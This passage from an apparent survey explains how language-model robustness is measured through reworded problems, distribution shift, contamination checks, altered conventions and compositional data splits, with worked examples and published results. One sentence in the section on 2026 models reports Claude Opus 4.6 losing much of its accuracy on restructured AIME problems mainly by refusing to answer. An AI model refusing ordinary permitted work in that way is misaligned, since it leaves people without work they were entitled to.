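To compare how the models processed the two versions, the researchers converted the internal state at each layer into the token it favoured. The tokens for the two versions began to differ about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in other pairs. The researchers then copied the internal state from the original problem into the variant, at the tokens where the texts differed. Doing this at a single layer often restored the right answer in Llama 3. It almost never did in Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that the effect of the change had spread over many layers in those models.

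The paper sorts failures into three types on this basis and reports that the type predicts how easy they are to repair. The best repair fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's, so most failures remained even in Llama, where they seemed easiest to locate. With only one model per type, the effect of the type can't be separated from other differences between the models.

### Models of late 2025 and 2026

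New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o even in 2024, and the same seems to hold for newer models on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses problems from the AIME, a US school competition, reports that all the models it tested handled what it calls semantic substitutions relatively well. The large drops came from changes to the structure of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, but mainly because it refused to answer.

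An average can still hide individual problems on which a model is fragile. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) looks for these by taking problems that a model, such as gpt-oss-120b, always solves in their original form and applying seven kinds of change, including new names, distracting material and typing errors. It labels the model's success robust if the largest drop in accuracy is at most 10 points, and spurious if it is at least 25. If the evaluator ran each kind of change ten times, even a model with a 95% chance of success on every version would show a drop of at least 25 points on one or more of the seven kinds about 8% of the time.

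Changes that make a problem harder still lower the scores of strong models. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to be more difficult, and accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% of its original value. Even GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking scored lower. These relative percentages exaggerate some of the changes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 80% drop on AIME problems was a fall from five correct answers out of 30 to one. Because the rewritten problems were meant to be harder, the lower scores can't show whether the models overlooked what had changed. The wrong answers to altered puzzles on Humanity's First Exam are more direct evidence that models still overlook changes to a problem.

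## Testing on different questions with the task held fixed

The tests so far compare a model's answers to different versions of one question. A test of distribution shift instead compares the model's scores on two separate sets of questions. The mix of inputs differs between the sets, but the rule for a correct answer stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, to distinguish it from cases where the rule changes too.

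A model can score lower on a second set of questions just because that set has a larger share of harder problems. Suppose a model solves 95% of one-step problems and 75% of three-step problems. It scores 91% on a set where 80% of the problems are one-step and the rest are three-step, but 81% on a set where only 30% are one-step.

Now suppose the second set also has a stricter answer key, which cuts accuracy on three-step problems to 65%. The score drops by another 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula for splitting a change in this way. For accuracy, let a₀(x) be the chance that the model gets question x right under the old rule, and a₁(x) the chance under the new one. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new sets. Then

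change in score = (E₁[a₀] − E₀[a₀]) + E₁[a₁ − a₀].

Here the first term is −10 points and the second is −7. A well-designed test makes the second term zero. Even then, the first term can have two causes, which *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates. The new set may contain more hard questions of a familiar kind, or more questions of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Only a loss on unfamiliar questions suggests that the model's ability is fragile.

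### Varying one factor

A controlled shift changes one chosen factor, such as the topic of the text, the group of users who wrote it, or a convention like the number base. The evaluator has to match or measure everything else. Many studies skip this step, and Hupkes and colleagues found that a growing share claim to test generalisation without examining how the test data relate to the training data, probably because developers often keep the training data private.

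*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) shows how to change the questions while holding the task fixed. The team made four new test sets for SQuAD, using passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They matched the lengths of the passages, and paid workers wrote the questions with the same interface and instructions as for the original. On the new Wikipedia set, which served as a control for the procedure, scores differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average, on a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the reference answer.

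Across more than 100 models, scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Members of the team also took the tests, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The reviews were therefore not much harder for people, though they may have been harder for models in ways that people don't notice. People's scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a reading test whose makers used a different procedure, so a model's drop between those two would be much harder to interpret.

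Even here, changing the source of the text changes several things at once. Amazon reviews differ from Wikipedia in topic, spelling and style, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

### Separating difficulty from the shift

Suppose a model trained on source A scores 85% on new questions from A and 70% on questions from B. The shift does not explain the whole 15-point drop, because even a model of the same kind trained on B scores only 74% on B.

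| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 85% | 70% |
| Trained on B | | 74% |

So four points are due to the shift, and the other eleven to B being harder:

85 − 70 = (74 − 70) + (85 − 74).

In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) call the 15-point gap the source drop, the 4-point gap the target drop and the 11-point gap the in-domain difference.

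This comparison assumes that both models were trained equally well. If B had fewer training examples than A, and a full-sized set would have raised the 74% to 79%, the shift would account for nine points rather than four. Near-copies of B's test questions in B's training data would inflate the 74% and make the shift's effect look too large. "Harder" also means harder for this kind of model to learn from these data, which could be because B's answer key has more errors. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so a gap of four could be due to chance. Since both models answer the same questions from B, McNemar's test can be used to check this.

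Equal training is often impractical because labelled data from the new source are scarce. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for studying shifts, instead replaces only part of the original training data with data from the new source. One of its tasks is finding ears of wheat in photographs. Models trained on European fields scored 49.6% on fields elsewhere, while models trained on a mixture scored 63.3%. Both were tested on the same regions, so the gap can't be explained by denser wheat being harder to count.

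Calderon and colleagues applied their split to more than 14,000 shifts, covering 21 models and seven tasks. When language models got four worked examples in the prompt instead of further training, the in-domain difference accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in the source drop, depending on the task. Some of this is unavoidable, because the in-domain difference is part of the source drop. But the source and target drops also differed greatly in size. In sentiment analysis, GPT-4's worst source drop was 11 points and its worst target drop was 2.

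A shift can hurt a model's performance even when its score rises. Suppose a model trained on C scores 70% on C and 85% on an easier source D, while a model trained on D scores 90% on D. The first model scores five points lower on D because it was trained on C.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, made this kind of comparison with real prompts. Their method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They kept about 479,000 opening messages classified as English, each with the model's first reply, and divided them in three ways:

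- by time, into twelve equal parts that they call months,
- by user group, according to how early people started and how many prompts they sent per day,
- by location, using nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

They paired training data from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 pairs: 64 across time, 56 between user groups and 72 between locations. They fine-tuned three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on each of the 27 different training sets, producing 81 models. The 27 sets hold about 225,000 prompts. The paper also gives a figure of 4.68 million training prompts, which counts a set again for every pair that uses it.

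GPT-4o then compared each model with a second one that had the same starting point but was trained on data from the same part as the test prompts. For each of 100 prompts per pair, it chose the better reply or declared a tie. Because both models answered the same prompts, a loss can't be due to the new prompts being harder. In the earlier example, this corresponds to comparing 70% with 74%, not with 85%.

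LENS measures the distance between two sets of prompts in four ways, using 1,000 prompts from each. MAUVE groups prompts by their embeddings and compares how often prompts from each set fall into each group. The Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words the sets share. Perplexity measures how poorly the trained model predicts the new prompts. The table leaves out the published perplexity averages because they are around 0.01, and perplexity can't be less than 1, so they must be on some other scale.

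| | Time | User group | Location | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (1 = no shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (0.5 = no shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (higher = more alike) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Comparisons lost to the rival | 44% | 87% | 88% | |
| Comparisons won | 37% | 2% | 1% | |
| Ties | 16% | 9% | 9% | |

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons the models lost. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing replies were. The effect across time looks modest, since the models lost 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, but it grew as the training data got older. For example, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%.

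The results for user groups and locations are surprisingly one-sided, given that the two models had the same starting point and similar training. The distance measures don't explain this, because user groups differ less from each other than months do, yet the loss rate for user groups is twice as high. One reason may be that the rival in the time comparisons trained on all months up to the test month, so its data overlapped with the other model's. Near-copies may be another reason. Heavy users often reused the same template, so removing identical prompts from the training data would leave many that are almost the same as the test prompts.

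The obvious control is to train two models on different random samples of all the prompts and have GPT-4o compare them. Each should win about as often as the other. The paper gives distances for 72 random pairs but no loss rates, so it's unclear how much of the 87% is due to the shift. The English filter also missed some text in other languages, such as a French example from Paris, so part of the shift between places is a change of language.

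### A new test matched to an old one

Evaluators can't retrain a company's private model on a new source, so they need another way to check difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. These problems are entirely new stories, unlike the redrawn templates of the previous section.

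They matched the two sets on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the permitted operations. They started with 2,108 problems and discarded any that a second person solved differently, which left 1,419. A quality check and the matching of answer sizes removed the rest. Then they tested the match in three ways:

- Annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
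- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two models that had not trained on GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets.

The first check is the most convincing. In the second, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4 if we treat the two rounds as separate samples, so the new set could be somewhat harder or much easier. The two old models could solve so few problems of this kind that a difference in difficulty would barely have changed their scores.

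In the paper's latest version (November 2024), accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new set. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points between two sets of this size. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set at almost every size, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers.

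If contamination caused the drops in accuracy, models that assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K should have larger drops. They did, but the link was weak. Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports it as r² = 0.36, while their analysis gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, which fits the other statistics better. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had a large drop even though it assigned the GSM8K text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, but their accuracy barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on benchmarks.

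*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that imperfect matching would produce the same gap as memorisation, and proposes an audit that measures whether surface features alone can distinguish the two sets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also concludes that the study doesn't separate contamination from other explanations. Poor matching would not easily explain why some model families lost 8 points and others none, but it could matter if the new problems differ in a way that only weaker models find hard.

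GSM1k has since lost its main advantage. Its questions are now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face, so newer models may have trained on them. Scale AI had already retired its *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, in January 2025. A matched test like this needs new questions, or at least private ones, each time it is run.

Rephrasing old problems takes less work than writing new ones. *MathConstruct* (2025) rephrased olympiad problems and found almost equal scores on both wordings. The largest gap, 4.0 points for o1-mini, was not significant after a correction for testing 12 models. However, a model that had memorised the solutions could reproduce them for either wording, so this check can miss contamination that new problems would reveal.

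### The same method under a new convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the method of a task and changed a convention that people usually take for granted. For example, the same procedure of adding and carrying gives 45 + 27 = 72 in base 10 and 73 in base 9. In base 9, 5 + 7 makes one nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

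Changing the base changes the right answer to "45 + 27", but this still fits the definition of a distribution shift if we count the base given in the prompt as part of the input. The rule, "give the sum in the stated base", is then unchanged, and only the mix of bases differs from what the model saw in training.

The study has 11 such tasks. In one, the model reads programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, it judges whether chess openings are legal after the knights and bishops swap places. Each task comes with an easier question to check that the model can follow the new convention, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If a model passes this check but fails the task, the instruction has at least affected its answers.

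GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 mostly did better than chance under the new conventions, but they consistently did worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal, but they admit this isn't always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A model asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key might recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

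The best evidence that familiarity mattered comes from comparing the new conventions with each other. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so it should have been harder than base 11 if difficulty were the main cause. GPT-4 also placed guitar chords more accurately in a popular alternative tuning than in rare ones. But models that did well under the usual conventions generally did well under the new ones too, so the study did not find a sharp divide between reasoning and recall.

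These models are from 2023, and current ones that work through a sum digit by digit would probably show a smaller gap in arithmetic. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the wording and numbers of GSM8K problems but redefines the arithmetic operators, and uses the changed problems to look for contamination in four small models. The test counts how often a model's confidence in a text falls when it is given other examples from the same set, which may happen if the text was in its training data. Confidence fell for 21% to 78% of the original problems, depending on the model, and for none of the redefined ones.

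The paper concludes that the models must have memorised the original text. But examples with redefined operators also show a model how the new operators work, which would raise its confidence even if it had memorised nothing. A better control would be new problems with the ordinary operators.

### Changing a few words and the meaning

People sometimes use language models in place of human participants in psychology studies. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's moral judgements closely matched people's. Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether the match would hold when the meaning of the scenarios changed. They changed a few words in each of 30 short scenarios, for example replacing "wrongfully convicted prisoners" with "rightfully convicted prisoners". Like the controls in an invariance test, these edits should usually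 change the response.

The rating scale, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and the instructions stayed the same. After exclusions, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios. The researchers ran each query ten times on four models, including CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on data from psychology experiments.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | CENTAUR |
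|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in rating after rewording | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Correlation with people, original scenarios | | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

People's average rating for campaigning to release the prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. When a sentence about taking a shortcut to win a marathon was changed to one about running on the course to win it, people's average rose from −2.51 to 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed near −4. The new sentence describes nothing wrong, so the model probably judged it by its resemblance to the original.

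The correlations exaggerate the contrast. Most of the original scenarios are clearly good or clearly bad, so any rater who can tell the two apart will closely match people's ratings. The reworded scenarios are often ambiguous or absurd, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people's average ratings move towards the middle. A model can also differ from the average human rating without misreading the scenario. People approved of trapping rats (1.24) and GPT-4o-mini did not (−1.59), but that may be a disagreement about rats.

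The evidence for Llama and CENTAUR is more mixed. Their ratings changed about half as much as people's. The correlation between their original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests, but a separate regression found that their ratings responded differently from people's. The study covers only 30 scenarios and four models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't establish that every model will fail, but it gives good reason to check a model against people before using it as a substitute for them.

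Newer research suggests that the problem may not disappear as chatbots improve. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study that found that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect has grown with each model generation. This failing is different from missing a changed word, since a model could detect that the prisoners are now rightfully convicted and still give a rating that few people would.

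## Building splits with familiar parts in new combinations

An evaluator has to control both the training data and the test questions to build a compositional split, so most of this research trains small models from scratch on artificial languages. The results don't carry over directly to large pretrained models, which may have already seen the test combinations.

### SCAN and COGS

In 2018, Lake and Baroni published SCAN, the source of the "jump twice" example in the first section. Some of its roughly 20,000 commands are less obvious, such as "look opposite left", which becomes LTURN LTURN LOOK. People easily understand new combinations like "jump twice", since anyone who learns a new verb "dax" also understands "dax twice". According to *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), Lake and Baroni concluded that the neural networks of the time lacked the systematicity that people show.

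Kim and Linzen wanted a test closer to English. In COGS, the model translates a sentence into a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat and does the smiling in event x₂. Each variable's number is the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. The training set of 24,155 examples has 21 deliberate gaps, and 1,000 test sentences target each gap. Here are four of them.

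| Gap | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to object (lexical) | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Active to passive (lexical) | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Modified object to modified subject (structural) | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Deeper nesting (structural) | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

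In a lexical gap, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it never appeared during training. In a structural gap, a whole phrase structure appears in a new place or is nested more deeply than in training. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) classifies 18 of the 21 gaps as lexical and three as structural.

Kim and Linzen trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Both scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training, but only 16% to 35% on the gaps. Scores on the gaps also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. The structural gaps were harder than the lexical ones, and *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) is named after this result. The parser in *Structural Generalization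 on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) showed the same contrast, scoring 100% on all 18 lexical gaps and 0% on modified subjects.

That parser solved both nesting gaps, but they are nearly impossible for an ordinary Transformer, for a reason unrelated to nesting. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) note in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that the test formulas contain variable names that never occur in training. The variables are numbered by word position, so longer sentences need higher numbers.

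### Measuring how new the combinations are

Evaluators had also split data by length or by withholding whole sentence patterns. According to Google's blog post *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), it was unclear which kind of split measured compositionality better. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how compositional any split is and to search for the most demanding one. They applied it to SCAN and to CFQ, a new data set of 239,357 questions such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The model must translate each question into a database query.

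1. Count the atoms. A program generated the CFQ questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it applied to each question. Every rule is an atom.
2. Count the compounds, which are groups of linked rule applications. A compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one gets a low weight, to avoid counting the same thing twice.
3. Compare the two sets. If pₖ is the share of item k in training and qₖ its share in the test, the divergence is D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1 − α). It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.
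4. Search for a split. A program starts with two empty sets and alternately adds an example to training or to the test, each time choosing one that keeps both divergences close to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck.

Because the exponent for compounds is low, the measure depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often.

| Shares of the two compounds in training | D with α = 0.5 | D with α = 0.1 |
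|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Keysers and colleagues looked for splits with the highest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. On CFQ they reached a compound divergence of about 0.70. Splitting by query length gave 0.18, and withholding question or query patterns gave less than 0.01. They then trained three kinds of model on random splits and on these maximum-divergence splits.

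| Model | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

On CFQ, the models' most common mistake was leaving out part of the question, such as the words "executive produced". Across splits with different divergence targets, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.88. Differences in length between the training and test sets predicted accuracy much less well, with an R² of at most 0.22.

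Splits with nearly the same compound divergence can differ greatly in difficulty. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ all have a compound divergence between 0.69 and 0.71. The models scored between 29% and 37% on the first split, but if the averages in the table weight the three splits equally, they must have averaged less than 14% on the other two.

### A perfect split that training does not settle

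Suppose the training set contains "walk twice" and "jump thrice", and the test set contains "walk thrice" and "jump twice", all equally often. If we count words as atoms, each of the four words makes up a quarter of both sets, so the atom divergence is

1 − 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.

Because no compound occurs in both sets, every product in the sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1, so the split has the best possible values on both measures.

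But a model trained from scratch doesn't know English. All it has to go on is

walk twice → WALK WALK
jump thrice → JUMP JUMP JUMP.

At least two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under one, "twice" and "thrice" mean how many times to perform the action. Under the other, "walk" always means WALK WALK, "jump" always means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and the second word means nothing. A model that follows the second rule will answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP JUMP, without having overlooked anything in its training data.

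Adding the one-word commands "walk" and "jump" to the training set would eliminate the second rule. The atom divergence would rise only to 0.014, still within Keysers and colleagues' limit, and the compound divergence would stay at 1. So we can't tell from these two numbers whether a split is solvable.

Even then, the model has seen "twice" only with "walk", so it has to assume that "twice" does the same thing to "jump". Researchers disagree about how much a test may require a model to assume.

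### The debate on fair splits

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) argues that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalisation it requires. To make this precise, the paper defines a simple learner that breaks each example into steps and memorises what every operation does to every input it sees. A split is fair if this learner answers every test example correctly.

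Moisio and colleagues explain that, when applied to COGS, the criterion allows an operation to receive a new input if it has the same logical form as the inputs in training. Testing "hedgehog" as an object is therefore fair, because its formula looks like those of other nouns. All three structural gaps in COGS fail the criterion. For example, using "the cake on the table" as a subject is unfair because the formula for a modified phrase has a different form from that of any subject in training.

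In 2025, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argued that the modified-subject gap is not a well-posed problem. Moisio and colleagues report that Jabbar and colleagues showed the gap becomes easier when some of the test sentences are added to the training data, and that pretrained models, which have already been trained on such phrases, handle it without difficulty. Jabbar and colleagues also made lexical gaps harder by removing similarities between the held-out word and other words of its class.

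Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that these structural gaps are harder than these lexical ones. They accept that meeting the criterion is enough to make a split fair, but not that a fair split has to meet it. They point out that Geiger and colleagues describe the criterion as sufficient in one place and as a minimal requirement in another. They also argue that people can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never encountered, so it is reasonable to expect the same of models.

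The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because an adult reader has met many kinds of modified phrase in every position, while the COGS training set has only one kind and puts it only in objects. Every training sentence is consistent with a rule that "on the table" can't modify a subject. Moisio and colleagues' own experiments show how much more evidence a Transformer needs to learn that it can.

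### More kinds of phrase in training

They attribute the difference between lexical and structural gaps to type diversity, the number of different constructions in the training data that build a phrase of a given type. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" use the same noun-phrase construction, while "a cat on a mat" uses another. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three constructions for noun phrases: a common noun, a proper name, and a noun with a prepositional phrase such as "on a mat". The training data therefore gives a model plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that noun phrases are.

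Wu, Manning and Potts raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 24.7% in 2023 by adding phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to the training set. They attributed the gain to word order and the numbering of variables. When Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 32.0% with the new phrases in both subjects and objects, but only 0.2% with them in subjects alone. If order and numbering were the cause, adding the phrases to subjects alone should have been enough. The phrases in objects probably helped because prepositional phrases also appear there, which is evidence that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable.

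Next, they added more kinds of phrase one after another. Each row of the table includes the additions above it.

| Training set | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases in objects only | 1.7% |
| + phrases such as "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + verb tenses | 73.3% |
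| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the rise, because the training set in the first row includes enough extra sentences of the old kinds to match the last row in size. Verb tenses add no variety to noun phrases, and the 4-point gain from adding them is well within the variation between runs. That variation is large (a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses), but the overall trend is clear.

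This result partly supports both sides of the debate. A Transformer can learn to use a familiar structure in a new position, but the original COGS training set gave it too little evidence to do so, which is the practical worry behind the fairness criterion. More diverse training data also doesn't solve every case. Moisio and colleagues tested 13 of the 17 cases in SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural gaps. Their changes to the training data and the formula format raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses reached only about 2%.

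### Higher divergence with higher accuracy

Moisio and colleagues also made 120 training sets for a modified SCAN and kept the test the same. They added as many as 90 nonsense verbs that behave like "walk", and new constructions for phrases and whole commands. Models failed almost completely on a held-out verb or structure when the training set had few others of its type, but reached 60% to 90% accuracy when there were many. The pattern was much the same for verbs and structures.

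They then measured the compound divergence of each split. For the held-out verb, they report an average correlation of 0.94 between compound divergence and accuracy over 24 settings, each apparently covering five levels of verb diversity. A correlation based on five points is imprecise, but accuracy tended to rise with compound divergence, the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues found on CFQ.

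The formula explains how both can be true. In the last row of the table of exponents, training contains only one of the two test compounds, and the divergence is 0.46. Now add nonsense verbs until compounds with those verbs make up 90% of the training set. The share of the compound that also occurs in the test falls from 100% to 10%, and the divergence rises to

1 − 0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.57.

The test is unchanged, and the training data contains more evidence that verbs are interchangeable. So compound divergence goes up when the test becomes less familiar, as in CFQ, but also when training includes more material that the test doesn't use.

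The two experiments also differ in atom divergence. Keysers and colleagues kept it at or below 0.02, but in the SCAN variants it rises with the number of added verbs. The new result therefore doesn't overturn the CFQ finding for splits built by the original method, but it shows that one can't compare the difficulty of two splits by their compound divergence alone.

Adding the wrong kind of variety to training data can lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in training, adding 90 phrase constructions lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. The training set stayed roughly the same size, so each construction had fewer examples.

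### New combinations that do an old job

A split can also be too easy. Suppose one program keeps only the vowels in a word and then sorts them, and another sorts the letters and then keeps only the vowels. The two programs give the same output for every word; for example, both turn "dcfoji" into "io". If the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the model can reuse what it learned about the whole program without combining any steps. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this match between programs composition equivalence.

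Researchers trained small Transformers on sequences of two to six functions. Direct models gave only the final output, while step-by-step models also wrote out the result of each function. In one data set, each of the six functions replaced every letter with another according to a random table, so no two sequences had the same overall effect. Direct models learned the training sequences but scored 0% on new ones, even with only two functions. When the researchers padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, many sequences became equivalent and the direct models scored nearly 100%. Step-by-step models were almost perfect in both cases.

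Unlike in the "walk twice" example, the training data here can settle the right answers. Suppose the test asks for function a followed by b, and training includes "a then d", "c then d" and "c then b". One can work out the missing table by applying "a then d", undoing "c then d" and applying "c then b". In symbols, with the function on the right applied first,

(b∘c) ∘ (d∘c)⁻¹ ∘ (d∘a) = b∘c∘c⁻¹∘d⁻¹∘d∘a = b∘a.

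Training covered 24 of the 30 possible pairs, so such routes are common. The direct models simply failed to learn how to use them.

The second data set used string functions such as sorting and removing vowels. Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
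|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Gemma3-1B, a pretrained Google language model with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on these sequences. Its accuracy was high when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data and poor when none did.

The researchers defined "equivalent" very loosely in this experiment. They linked two sequences if they gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs, then grouped all sequences connected by a chain of links into one class. For sequences of six functions, this produced only 14 classes. In the two classes shown in the paper, the sequences differ mainly in their last two functions, so keeping a whole class out of training may also keep out certain endings. When the researchers required 95% agreement, direct models scored 84% with supposedly no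 equivalents in training. The researchers attribute this to weaker equivalents that stayed in. The letter-replacement experiment is cleaner evidence because its sequences have no equivalents, weak or strong.

Missing endings are an example of poor module coverage. Coverage is good when each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, about as often in training as in the test. For positions, Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

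D_pos = average over positions j of Σᵢ qᵢⱼ ln(qᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the share of training sequences with function i in position j, and qᵢⱼ is the share of test sequences. It is 0 for a perfect match and infinite if the test puts a function where training never did. A similar formula compares neighbouring pairs. In the "walk twice" split, the mismatch is 0 for positions and infinite for pairs. As the mismatch for positions grew, accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step models.

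Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of real programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the test problems, but barely rose without them. The researchers acknowledge they could not control the length or structure of these programs, so the equivalence between solutions may not be the only cause of the difference.

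### Checks before blaming the model

These checks help to establish whether a low score is due to the model or to the split.

- Train the same model on a random split of the same data and the same size. If it does badly there too, the new combinations are not the main problem.
- Confirm that every symbol the test needs occurs in training, in the outputs as well as the inputs. The nesting gaps in COGS fail this check.
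- Try to write a second rule that fits every training example but gives different answers on the test. If there is a simple one, add examples that rule it out. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) does something related for COGS without training a model, by working out which words or structures a learner must treat as alike before the training set covers each gap. For five gaps where a word appears only on its own in training, the learner has to treat words of the same class as interchangeable.
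- Count the constructions of the tested type in training. To compare lexical with structural gaps, give both types a similar number.
- Compare how often each part occurs in each position and next to each neighbour, and make sure that only the intended combinations are missing.
- Run the training and test combinations on about 1,000 inputs and look for matching outputs. Equivalents raise scores, so a drop from an earlier split may only mean that the new one has fewer of them.
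- Change the output format in ways that keep its meaning, and accept any equivalent answer. On one type of SLOG question, Moisio and colleagues' models wrongly used the question mark more than once in 63.2% of formulas when the terms followed the order of the sentence, but in 18.1% when the terms came in another order.
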